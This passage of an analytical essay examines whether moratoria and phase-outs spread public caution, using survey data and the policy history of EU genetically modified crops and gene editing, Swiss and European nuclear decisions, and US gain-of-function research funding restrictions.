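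The dates of particular bans mostly favour the view that governments followed opinion:

- Austria had the lowest support of the fifteen members in 1996, at 22%. It banned its first modified maize early the next year, and in 2010 support was 23%.
- In Germany support fell from 47% in 1996 to 22% in 2005. The government banned MON 810 in 2009, and support in 2010 was still 22%.
- Hungary banned MON 810 in January 2005. Support was 29% later that year and 32% in 2010.
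- France fits less well. Support fell from 23% in 2005 to 16% in 2010, and the government banned MON 810 in between, in 2008. But the largest French fall, from 43% to 28%, had come by 1999.

A ban might still keep support low by preventing a recovery. In the United Kingdom, which had no ban, support rose from 35% to 44% between 2005 and 2010. In Spain, which grew more modified maize than any other EU member, it fell from 53% to 35%, so growing the crops did not guarantee a recovery.

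Canada's experience also suggests that people can dislike modified food without a moratorium. Canada never halted approvals, planted modified crops on a large scale and joined the trade complaint against Europe. Yet Gaskell and colleagues found that Canadians and Europeans held fairly similar views of modified food in 2005, while Americans considered it much more beneficial and less risky. Europeans' caution about modified food has lasted, but the moratorium was probably more a result of that caution than a cause of it.

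### Similar foods, medicine and nanotechnology

The 2010 survey also asked about an apple made resistant to disease by adding a gene. Among people with an opinion, 33% supported the apple if the gene came from another species (transgenesis), and 55% supported it if the gene came from another apple or a plant that breeders could cross with an apple (cisgenesis). The cisgenic apple had majority support in 24 countries, including Austria. Both methods involve altering genes in a laboratory, so many people evidently objected to something narrower than genetic modification.

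Only 18% supported cloning farm animals, less than the support for modified food. The European Commission report relates this to a broad belief that natural food is better, which also shows in the popularity of organic and local produce. Such a belief would make people dislike both modified crops and cloned animals, so one dislike need not have caused the other.

Medical uses of the same science were far more popular. For the 2005 survey, Gaskell and colleagues asked people whether each of four technologies was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. They then looked at the roughly half of respondents whose answers fit one of three common patterns: seeing no risk and supporting the technology, supporting it despite seeing a risk, or rejecting it on all four counts. The last column below gives the share who rejected it.

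| Technology | Support, sees no risk | Support despite risk | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified food | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| Gene therapy (treating disease by altering genes) | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Pharmacogenetics (fitting drugs to a patient's genes) | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology | 66% | 25% | 9% |

Many people thought gene therapy was risky, but most of them accepted the risk because they expected the therapy to cure diseases. A general aversion to technological risk would have reduced support for gene therapy as well as for genetically modified crops.

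Nanotechnology, which builds materials and devices from individual atoms and molecules, is the best test of whether caution about modified crops spread to other technologies. It was new, many people expected it to cause the next major dispute, and Eurobarometer surveys covered it from 2002, during the moratorium. Optimism about it rose between 2002 and 2005, by which time optimists outnumbered pessimists by eight to one. Europeans also considered it more useful than Americans and Canadians did, and had more confidence in its regulation. The survey team found "no evidence" that opposition to modified food reflected a wider disenchantment with science and technology, and described that opposition as an exception.

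These results are reassuring but have limits. In 2005 about 42% of Europeans had no opinion on nanotechnology, and it is easy to be optimistic about something that has not yet affected you. By 2010 the share of pessimists had doubled, from 5% to 10%, and the EU-wide index for nanotechnology, calculated with the formula above, had fallen from about 60 to 52. The index for biotechnology fell by a similar amount over the same period, so people may have become more doubtful about new technologies generally, although optimism about wind, solar and nuclear power rose.

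Countries with cultivation bans were also less supportive of nanotechnology. In 2010, an average of 56% of people with an opinion in those countries supported its use in consumer products, compared with 65% in countries that grew modified crops. This gap is weak evidence that caution about modified crops spread to other technologies. Austria and Greece, at 48% each, account for most of it, while Hungary had a ban but 68% support, and Portugal grew modified maize but had only 51% support. There is also no earlier measurement to show whether the gap existed before the bans.

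Scientists and officials did become more careful. The European Commission report describes nanotechnology researchers and policy makers who wanted to avoid repeating the "GM food saga". Researchers in synthetic biology, who aim to build new organisms from genetic parts, also took up ethical and social questions when the field had almost no practical applications. These scientists and officials were more cautious about provoking the public than about the technology itself. They had learned this caution from the whole dispute over modified food, of which the moratorium was only one part.

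### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

In law, by contrast, the restriction did spread to a newer technology, gene editing. The 2001 directive covers organisms with genes altered in a way that does not happen naturally, but it exempts some older methods. One is mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and look for useful plants among the random mutations. Gene editing tools such as CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, can produce a chosen mutation. The resulting plant may contain no foreign DNA and may have only changes that could have arisen by chance.

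A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and several allied groups argued in court that such plants did not deserve the exemption. According to the European Commission's summary, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in July 2018 that organisms made with the new mutagenesis techniques fall under the legislation on genetically modified organisms. The judges reasoned that the exemption was meant for methods with a long safety record, and that the new techniques might pose dangers similar to those of transgenesis. The ruling meant that a plant with one deliberate mutation needed full approval, even though plants with thousands of random mutations from radiation remained exempt.

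The judgment is clear evidence of legal spread, but the moratorium's role in it is less certain. The 1990 directive, which predated the moratorium, already regulated plants by the technique used and exempted mutagenesis, so a court could have reached the same result if approvals had never stopped. But the moratorium made the result matter more, because governments had demanded strict labelling and tracing rules as a condition of ending it. Gene-edited plants now faced those rules too, along with national cultivation bans.

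### The EU law of 2026

The EU then spent eight years undoing much of the ruling. National governments asked the Commission for a study in 2019, and in 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law for plants made with "new genomic techniques". Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2025, and governments approved it in April 2026, according to the DFG's *New Breeding Techniques for Plants* (2026). Parliament finished adopting the law, Regulation 2026/1388, on 17 June 2026.

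The law applies to plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis and divides them into two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, the plants and their products are exempt from the legislation on modified organisms, as the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* explains. Plants with more extensive changes go into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and approval.

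Some of the old caution remains. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Those two traits dominated the modified crops of the 1990s. Legislators stopped treating gene editing itself as suspect but remained suspicious of the products that started the dispute. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, list other remaining limits, including restrictions in organic farming and the lack of a similar route for gene-edited animals and microorganisms.

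Critics think the law weakens oversight too much. Thomas Waitz, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, argues in *Why I voted against deregulation New Genomic Techniques* that over 90% of plants made with the new techniques will be exempt from risk assessment and tracing, and that only seed will carry a label. Patents were also contested, because small breeders and farmers fear depending on a few large companies. The Brussels Times reports in *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) that the law forbids patents on traits that occur in nature and keeps farmers' right to save and replant seed.

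The law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then gene-edited plants remain under the old rules, and the Commission must still decide what breeders have to submit to prove that a plant belongs in category 1. By the time the law applies, the 2018 ruling will have governed gene-edited crops for ten years, a long delay for breeders but far shorter than the continuing restriction on older modified crops. *Review 606*, published by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against modified food, describes an industry that failed to remove the restrictions on existing modified organisms but won looser rules for new ones, first in the United Kingdom and then in the EU.

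### Switzerland's repeated extensions

Switzerland, which is not in the EU, shows that a moratorium can last past its original end date. On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year halt to growing genetically modified crops. Parliament had extended it three times by 2021, according to the business federation economiesuisse in *Parlament beschliesst Ausnahme für neue Verfahren im Gentech-Moratorium*, and then extended it again to the end of 2025.

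The reasons for continuing the moratorium changed over time. When the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, proposed the extension to 2025, it said it needed time to work out how the law should treat new techniques. It also wanted to find ways to keep modified and unmodified goods apart so that consumers could choose. Its legal review concluded that gene-edited plants count as genetically modified, so the moratorium, which voters had adopted seven years before CRISPR, blocked the use of that technique on Swiss farms too.

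Parliament asked for a draft law by mid-2024 that would exempt edited plants from the moratorium if they contain no foreign genes and offer some added benefit to farming, the environment or consumers. The Swiss federal government said it would miss the deadline and promised a draft for early 2026, so Parliament needed to extend the moratorium again. The lower house voted to do so by 153 to 42 in March 2025, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). Nobody in the upper house voted against the extension. The committee behind the bill had wanted it to expire at the end of 2027, but the government asked for five years and Parliament agreed, as Swissinfo reports. The moratorium now runs until the end of 2030, 25 years after the 2005 vote.

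Herzog and Parson's observation that a long moratorium can become the new status quo fits this history well. Each extension was easier to agree on than a permanent rule, and new techniques gave another reason for delay. But the moratorium became the status quo mainly in law and politics. Swiss support for genetically modified food fell from 34% in 1996 to 20% in 2010, a smaller drop than the average in either group of EU countries. Swiss support for nanotechnology in 2010 was 63%, slightly above the EU average of 61%.

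The EU's new law has increased the pressure for change in Switzerland. Schuller reports in *Gentech* that both supporters and opponents of gene editing there responded to it by calling for action. The Swiss government has drafted a law on new breeding technologies, but the industry association scienceindustries complains in *Nach Verabschiedung der EU-Regeln für neue Züchtungsverfahren* (2026) that its conditions would make the techniques very hard to use in practice. The association has an obvious interest in looser rules, but if it is right, Swiss caution could continue even after the moratorium stops applying to gene editing.

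## Nuclear phase-outs and their reversals

Swiss voters halted the building of nuclear plants in 1990, fifteen years before they halted genetically modified crops. The moratorium expired on schedule after ten years, and in 2003 voters declined to renew it. Austria, Sweden, Italy and Germany went further and decided to give up nuclear power. If halting a technology makes people fear it, these decisions should have made people more cautious than a moratorium would, because they had no end date and most applied to plants that were already working.

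### Four decisions to give up nuclear power

| Country | Decision | Trigger | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum, 1978 | Domestic protest | The ban still holds |
| Sweden | Referendum, 1980 | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010 |
| Italy | Referendums, 1987 and 2011 | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 | The last reactors closed in 1990; the cabinet backed a return in 2025 |
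| Germany | Laws of 2002 and 2011 | A new government, 1998; Fukushima, 2011 | The last reactors closed in April 2023 |

Austria had finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when 50.5% of voters rejected it in November 1978. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month. No accident prompted the vote, which came almost five months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Some conservatives voted against the plant because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost. The margin was only about 30,000 votes, so the result does not prove widespread fear. Austria nevertheless wrote the ban into its constitution in 1999.

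In 1980, Swedish voters chose among three proposals for an eventual nuclear phase-out. About 58% backed one of the two slower versions, which let Sweden finish the reactors it was building, and 39% wanted to close every reactor within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date. The number of working reactors then doubled, from six to twelve. Only two had closed for political reasons by 2010, when parliament voted to allow replacements. Owners shut another four over the following decade, mainly because the reactors were losing money.

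In 1987 large majorities of Italian voters repealed laws that helped the state find sites for nuclear plants. None of the referendum questions concerned closing existing reactors, but the government closed them anyway. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned to build new ones. After the Fukushima accident it suspended the plan for a year, and 94% of voters rejected it in June 2011. That figure overstates the opposition, because a referendum of this kind is valid only if half the electorate votes, which gave supporters of nuclear power a reason to stay at home. Turnout was about 55%.

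Germany changed its nuclear policy three times. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 that forbade new plants and limited how much electricity each existing reactor could still produce. In September 2010 a centre-right government extended the reactors' lives, by up to 14 years for the newer ones. After the Fukushima accident six months later, the same government reversed its decision.

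The temporary shutdown of March 2011 looked like a risk-management moratorium, because the government ordered a safety review at the same time. Goebel and colleagues report that the reviewers found German plants at least as safe as Fukushima Daiichi and thought the same sequence of events virtually impossible in Germany, though they suggested improvements to older plants. A separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and the government followed that advice. The lower house passed the phase-out with 513 of 600 votes. The halt therefore continued despite a fairly reassuring assessment, whereas such an assessment had ended the moratorium on recombinant DNA. After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas became scarce, the government kept the last three reactors running three and a half months past their deadline, until 15 April 2023.

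### Second thoughts in five countries

Sweden has moved furthest from its original decision. In 2023 it changed its target for electricity from "renewable" to "fossil-free", and in January 2024 it dropped its limits on the number and location of reactors. In May 2025 parliament approved state support for companies that build new reactors.

Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003. After the invasion of Ukraine, its government agreed to keep two reactors open until 2035, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out. That same year, the Italian cabinet approved a draft law to return to nuclear power. Denmark never had a nuclear power plant, and its parliament excluded nuclear power from energy planning in 1985. In 2025 the Danish government commissioned a study of small modern reactors, though it did not propose to lift the ban.

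Switzerland banned new nuclear plants in 2017 and may soon allow them again. In June 2026, parliament approved a government proposal to lift the ban, and more than 125,000 people then signed a petition for a referendum against it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on referendum against new nuclear power plants* (2026). The vote is on 28 February 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* lists the Greens, the Social Democrats, the Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre Party as opponents. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, the centre-right Radical-Liberals and business representatives campaigned for the "Stop the Blackout" initiative and are content with the government's proposal.

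Because the Swiss vote on such questions so often, their results give an unusually direct record of opinion before and after a moratorium.

| Year | Proposal | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Ten-year moratorium on new plants | 54.5% |
| 1990 | Phase-out | 47.1% |
| 2003 | Renewal of the moratorium | 41.6% |
| 2003 | Phase-out | 33.7% |
| 2016 | Closure of all reactors by 2029 | 45.8% |
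| 2017 | Energy law, including a ban on new plants | 58.2% |

Swiss support for a nuclear phase-out fell by 13 points between the votes of 1990 and 2003, a period that included the whole moratorium, and was higher again in 2016, after Fukushima. The proposals were not identical, and the 58.2% who approved the 2017 law were also voting to promote renewable energy. Still, the changes in support match the timing of the accidents much better than that of the moratorium. The 1990 vote came four years after Chernobyl, and the 2003 vote came seventeen years after it. The moratorium may even have weakened demand for a phase-out by giving opponents of nuclear power part of what they wanted, as the thermostatic model predicts.

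### Does a phase-out fix public opinion?

Opinion of nuclear power in the European Union improved while several national phase-outs were in force. In 2005, 32% of people were optimistic about it, 37% were pessimistic and 18% expected it to have no effect. By February 2010, optimists and pessimists were level at 39% each, and 10% expected no effect.

The European Commission report calls this the "Copenhagen effect", after the 2009 climate conference, and suggests that news about carbon emissions had improved the image of both nuclear and renewable energy. The improvement came from people who had previously expected no effect, while the share of pessimists did not fall. Even among people who were optimistic about solar power, 46% were optimistic about nuclear power and 42% were pessimistic.

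National differences were much larger than this change. In a 2008 Eurobarometer survey, about six in ten Swedes favoured nuclear power but only about one in seven Austrians did, although both countries had voted to do without it a generation earlier. One difference is that Swedes kept using nuclear electricity, while Austrians never started. Jasanoff, in *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, reports a similar explanation for the muted protests in France, which relied heavily on nuclear power. A halt may therefore preserve opposition if it comes before a technology has users, employees and towns that depend on it.

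Italy is a partial exception. It had no working reactors after 1990, yet support for nuclear power rose from about three in ten in 2005 to more than four in ten in 2008, and voters elected a government that wanted to bring it back. The Fukushima accident ended that plan within three months, which suggests that the recovery in support was fragile.

German opinion on the nuclear phase-out moved in both directions. Polls by the firm Infratest, which Goebel and colleagues cite, found that 62% wanted a complete phase-out in August 2010, before the Fukushima accident and just before the government extended the reactors' lives. On 14 March 2011, 71% did. The accident therefore added 9 points to an existing majority. In June 2011, 54% supported the new phase-out law and the speed with which politicians had agreed on it. In April 2023, when the last reactors closed, Infratest found that 59% thought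 the decision to leave nuclear power was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

These questions differed, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. But if the phase-out had taught Germans a lasting fear of nuclear power, we would not expect most of them to oppose the phase-out by the time it ended. High energy prices and the war in Ukraine are the most likely causes of the reversal. The thermostatic model may also explain some of it, since people who had wanted less nuclear power in 2010 had far less by 2023. Novus polls in 2022 also found majority support for building new reactors in Sweden, which was not closing any that year. This suggests that energy security, rather than the thermostatic effect, is the main explanation.

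### What the accident did and what the law did

It is hard to separate the effects of Fukushima from those of the decisions that followed it using polls. The German household survey described earlier is more useful for this because it recorded the date of each interview. The share of respondents who were "very concerned" about environmental protection was 28% before the accident, rose after it, and fell back after the government announced the phase-out law. Among people interviewed in 2012, concern was no higher than before Fukushima.

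Judging by the dates alone, the fall in concern could be due to the law or to the passage of time. Concern had begun to decline about six weeks after the accident, well before the announcement, and then dropped more sharply. Goebel and colleagues compared people by where they lived. Those whose nearest plant was one of the eight oldest reactors, which the law closed for good, were about twice as relieved by the announcement as other people. Fading news coverage would not obviously produce this pattern. But the researchers found no unusual reaction among people whose nearest plant was in France or Switzerland, where the German law did not apply. If relief depended on the local reactor closing, these people should have felt less of it.

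Green Party supporters' concern did not rise after Fukushima, perhaps because 53% of them were already very concerned. After the announcement, it fell by 8 points more than other people's. The Greens had campaigned for a phase-out since the early 1980s, so their answers may express satisfaction with a political victory as well as reduced fear. Women's concern rose by 2.5 points more than men's after the accident and fell by 6 points more after the announcement.

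Switzerland is a weak comparison. The share of Swiss people who ranked environmental protection above economic growth was 1.8 points higher in the winter of 2011–12 than two winters earlier. Goebel and colleagues take this as a sign that concern stayed high where no comparable policy relieved it. But the Swiss survey asked a different question, and its interviews were too far apart to show whether concern had risen and partly fallen again. The Swiss government had also announced in May 2011 that it would not replace its reactors, although it closed none immediately. The British survey measured life satisfaction and happiness instead of environmental concern, and neither changed after the accident.

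The result on risk in general is more relevant to the spread of caution. Germans rated their willingness to take risks on an 11-point scale, and about 11% normally chose one of the two most cautious answers. After Fukushima, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers found no increase on a broader measure, which counted half the population as risk averse. The accident thus led a small group of people to describe themselves as very cautious but didn't change how most others rated themselves.

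Neither Switzerland nor Britain had repeated measurements of risk aversion from the right period, so no country without a phase-out can serve as a comparison. The survey measures reactions to an announcement, most of them within a few months, so it cannot rule out a slow change over the years as reactors closed and a generation grew up without them.

### Risk-taking in Japan after the earthquake

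A Japanese study found a change in the opposite direction. Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2015), in *Do Risk Preferences Change?*, used a national survey that questioned 3,221 people a month or two before the earthquake of March 2011 and again a year later. It asked how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning 100,000 yen (about $1,000) and a 50% chance of winning nothing. The average prize is 50,000 yen, and the researchers turned each answer into a score:

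Risk aversion = 1 − (highest price the person would pay ÷ 50,000)

Someone indifferent to risk would pay the full 50,000 yen and score zero. The average score was 0.8, which corresponds to paying up to 10,000 yen. Before the earthquake, men averaged 0.74 and women 0.87.

The researchers then compared people by how strongly the ground had shaken where they lived, using the Japanese seismic scale, on which two steps correspond to about ten times the acceleration. Above level 4, at which many people are frightened, each two-step increase lowered men's risk aversion by about 0.06 relative to men in places with weaker shaking, roughly half the original gap between men and women. Men in the worst-shaken places also gambled more. Women became slightly more cautious, but this result was not robust, and the changes in men and women roughly cancelled out across the whole sample. The effect among men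 was still about as large five years later. That comparison used 2,076 people, according to the American Economic Association.

Together with the German results, this makes it hard to claim that disasters simply make societies more cautious. However, the study provides little evidence about nuclear power. The survey included none of the 11 municipalities that the Fukushima accident affected directly, and radiation levels varied too little among the others for the researchers to measure their effect. The study also cannot measure the effect of Japan's halt to nuclear power, in which every reactor had stopped by May 2012, because the halt applied to the whole country and the study compares places within it. If the halt had made all Japanese people slightly more cautious, the comparison would not have detected the change.

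### Gene technology, carbon storage and waste

If giving up nuclear power made people wary of new technology generally, optimism about biotechnology should have fallen in the countries that did so. The table shows the Eurobarometer index of this optimism, which begins in 1991 for countries that were then members of the European Community and later for Austria and Sweden.

| Country | Nuclear halt | 1991 | 1999 | 2005 | 2010 |
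|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Stopped building several reactors, 1984 | 82 | 61 | 75 | 74 |
| Italy | Referendum, 1987 | 65 | 21 | 65 | 48 |
| Sweden | Referendum, 1980 | – | – | 73 | 63 |
| Denmark | Excluded from planning, 1985 | 26 | −1 | 56 | 45 |
| Germany | Law, 2002 | 42 | 23 | 33 | 12 |
| Austria | Referendum, 1978 | – | 2 | 22 | −7 |
| France | None | 56 | 25 | 49 | 46 |
| United Kingdom | None | 53 | 5 | 50 | 50 |

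Whether a country halted nuclear power does not predict its score. In 1991, Spain was seven years into a nuclear moratorium and was the most optimistic country in the survey. Italy, four years after its referendum, was more optimistic than France, which was building a mostly nuclear electricity system. Austria scored lowest, but its people were also less optimistic about technology in general. Germany's score rose in the three years after the 2002 law and had fallen sharply by February 2010, when the government was planning to keep its reactors open for longer. The many other differences between countries could obscure a small effect of the halts, but not a large and general one.

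The nuclear dispute did have some influence on German rules for gene technology. In 1978 Germany's Constitutional Court held that parliament must make the basic decision for or against nuclear power. In 1989 a court in Hesse applied similar reasoning to gene technology. It blocked the chemical company Hoechst's plant for making insulin with modified bacteria, on the ground that no law had authorised the technology. Parliament passed a gene technology law the following year. Caution had spread from one field to another through legal reasoning, as in the European ruling on gene editing. But that reasoning came from how Germany had permitted nuclear power, and it spread more than a decade before the country decided to phase nuclear power out.

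Jasanoff argues instead that German hostility to biotechnology in the 1980s came from the Nazi era, which left a distaste for state-sponsored science and a fear of uncontrolled genetic experiments. More generally, she argues that countries have lasting political styles that shape their response to one danger after another. If she is right, German caution about nuclear power and biotechnology may have a common origin.

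In Germany, caution about nuclear waste seems to have spread to carbon storage, which also meant putting something unwanted underground for a very long time. Around 2009 energy companies proposed to capture carbon dioxide from power stations and bury it in the north and east of the country. Local opponents called the sites a *CO2-Endlager*, borrowing the word for a final nuclear waste repository from the long fight over nuclear waste. Their protests began before the 2011 nuclear phase-out, so that decision did not start them. A 2012 law allowed only small storage projects and let states refuse them, and no commercial-scale project followed. In November 2025 parliament loosened the law to allow storage beneath the seabed.

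Phase-outs may have made it easier to deal with nuclear waste. Germans had protested against a proposed repository at Gorleben since the 1970s, and in 2013, two years after the phase-out law, the political parties agreed to begin a new search for a site. With an end to nuclear power in sight, its opponents no longer had to worry that solving the waste problem would help keep reactors running. Sweden shows that a vote against nuclear power need not create lasting resistance to waste sites. The council in Östhammar, north of Stockholm, accepted a repository in 2020, and the national government approved it in 2022.

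### Wind and solar power

Countries that rejected nuclear power were often quick to adopt newer energy technologies. Renewable sources supplied about 6% of Germany's electricity in 2000 and more than half in 2023. Denmark became a world leader in wind power, which now supplies about half its electricity. In 2011, the year of its second referendum on nuclear power, Italy installed more solar capacity than any other country.

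Germans also paid for the change. Goebel and colleagues calculate that an average household spent about €185 in 2013 on the surcharge that financed renewable electricity. Figures from a price comparison website suggest that Fukushima increased demand for renewable electricity. Before the accident, 37% of customers who changed electricity supplier chose a renewable tariff. The share rose to 74% immediately afterwards and was still 64% a year later. People who switch suppliers are not typical of the population, but these figures record actual purchases.

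In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 84% of Europeans were optimistic about wind power and 87% about solar power, with only 4% pessimistic about either. Caution about nuclear power was compatible with enthusiasm for other energy technologies, and may have contributed to it. These figures rule out a general retreat from new energy technology. But many people wanted wind and solar power as a replacement for nuclear power, so the figures cannot show how a phase-out affects the reception of an invention that isn't expected to replace something people fear.

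## The gain-of-function pause and earlier limits on stem cell funding

The United States government has twice restricted contested biological research by refusing to fund it while leaving it legal, a milder measure than Germany's shutdown of working reactors. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells, which prompted California to fund the field itself. Public acceptance of the research rose while the limits lasted. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration paused funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous, and that pause has since grown into a much broader ban.

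### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, gives an organism a new property or strengthens an existing one. Many such experiments carry little risk, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) points out. The dispute concerns a small share of them, in which virologists make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious to learn what natural viruses might turn into. Supporters expect the results to help health officials recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics doubt that the benefits are large and fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

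The controversy began in late 2011, after two teams made a deadly strain of bird flu able to spread between mammals. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that 39 researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed in January 2012 to suspend such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent agency, set up a special review for proposals of this kind.

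Laboratory accidents led the government to impose its own pause in 2014. That year federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild flu culture with a deadly strain and found forgotten vials of smallpox. These incidents showed that even the country's leading laboratories had serious lapses, though none involved viruses that scientists had made more dangerous. On 17 October the government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals by the respiratory route. The pause was meant to manage risk and to last until the government had completed a review and adopted a new policy. Agency heads could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

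The pause applied to 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, called the other 11 "probably obsolete" by the end of the pause, as Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports. The assessment included two international symposia, a contractor's study of risks and benefits, and recommendations from a federal advisory board, and it took more than three years, far longer than the recombinant DNA pause.

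The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department introduced a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals. Collins did not consider this a very significant change, since the agency had funded some of the work during the pause. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the experiments, called the framework "a small step forward" but thought a proper review would reject them. He also wanted the funding moratorium to cover privately financed work.

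### How the restriction widened

| Policy | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 framework | One type of bird flu, then a second within six months | Special review |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new funding without an exemption |
| 2017 framework | Work likely to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen | Special review |
| 2024 policy | Work likely to produce a human pathogen that spreads widely and causes at least moderate disease | Special review |
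| 2026 policy | Work on any biological agent that risks one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | No federal funding |

The widening was uneven. The 2017 framework could apply to any pathogen, but it exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development and set a high threshold for danger. An advisory board reconsidered these rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, which was caused by a highly contagious but only modestly virulent virus. The board recommended lowering the threshold and ending the exemptions, and the government largely agreed in May 2024.

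Epstein thinks the 2024 policy extended extra scrutiny to little research that did not deserve it. But it dropped what Epstein considers the most important safeguard in the earlier rules. That safeguard let scientists create a dangerous pathogen only if something like it was a credible source of a future pandemic. Without it, a researcher could defend an experiment by arguing that basic knowledge may prove valuable in unpredictable ways.

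The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for stricter rules. By September, the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy. Reason (2025) reported that month that critics of the research feared the administration would not deliver one.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It forbids federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of the seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful, helping it spread and restoring an extinct one. The harm can be to health, farming or the economy. An independent board must review proposals that might fall under the ban, and scientists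 who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The list of outcomes is older than the 2014 pause. A 2012 federal policy on research that others could misuse also listed seven very similar experimental effects, but it covered only 15 pathogens and toxins and required a review. The 2026 policy removed the list of pathogens and replaced the review with a ban. Much of its breadth therefore comes from the 2012 rules.

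Some of the newly restricted work is far from the original concern. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the 2025 order led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The report adds that the suspensions stopped some antibody research, and quotes the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, who believes the policy is meant to chill all infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who wants tighter controls, worries that officials could apply the vague wording too loosely or too strictly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

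The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. The restrictions began with bird flu, but legislators and officials did not need the earlier pause to see a danger in mirror organisms, because prominent biologists had publicly warned against creating them in 2024 for reasons specific to these organisms. The policy does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

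Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects suspended in 2025 remained suspended after the policy came out. The suspension lasts until agencies have issued guidance and the review board exists. One clause gives agencies until mid-November 2026 (120 days) to issue the guidance, while another gives them 180 days, into January 2027. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

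Related fields have had mixed treatment. In October 2026 the NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife (SEJ, *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions*, 2026). Two months earlier the agency had proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with rules for all biological hazards, while promising to remove "red tape for low-risk research" (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

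States can go further than the federal government, which would need new legislation or regulations to control privately funded work. In 2023 Florida banned research likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens, whoever pays for it. Governor Ron DeSantis signed the ban along with measures against COVID-19 vaccine and mask mandates. Legislators in Texas and Wisconsin introduced similar bills that year.

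### The pause or the pandemic?

The timing suggests that the pandemic did much more than the pause to widen the restriction. From the end of 2017 until early 2020, the government had a working review process and approved some of the research. The tighter rules and the state ban came after people began to ask whether the COVID-19 virus had escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that received NIH money. Epstein writes that no definitive evidence supports either a laboratory origin or a natural one. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* argues that the dispute motivated the 2025 order and that the order was broad enough to stop a high school biology class.

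The pause still had some influence, because it gave critics a standard for judging officials. The NIH had decided that its grant for work in Wuhan did not fall under the 2014 pause or, later, the 2017 framework. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, of having funded gain-of-function research there. Fauci denied it. According to Epstein, they disagreed because Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that required the special review. Without the pause or framework, critics could still have attacked the grant, but they could not have accused officials of evading a restriction.

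The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* offers another explanation, arguing that specialists earned public distrust by treating what was always a political issue as a technical problem to settle among themselves. Critics of Asilomar made a similar complaint, yet the public did not turn against genetic engineering as it became routine. Excluding the public may do lasting damage mainly when something later seems to confirm people's fears.

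### What virologists stopped doing

In 2023, New York Times reporters interviewed nearly two dozen virologists, who described a profession-wide retreat from sensitive experiments. Some had stopped proposing work that might trigger a long review, even though the rules might have allowed it. One had waited more than a year for a decision on adding a mutation to a weakened coronavirus, although the mutation was already widespread among people. Another virologist's university asked him to take his name off a study done with colleagues in China.

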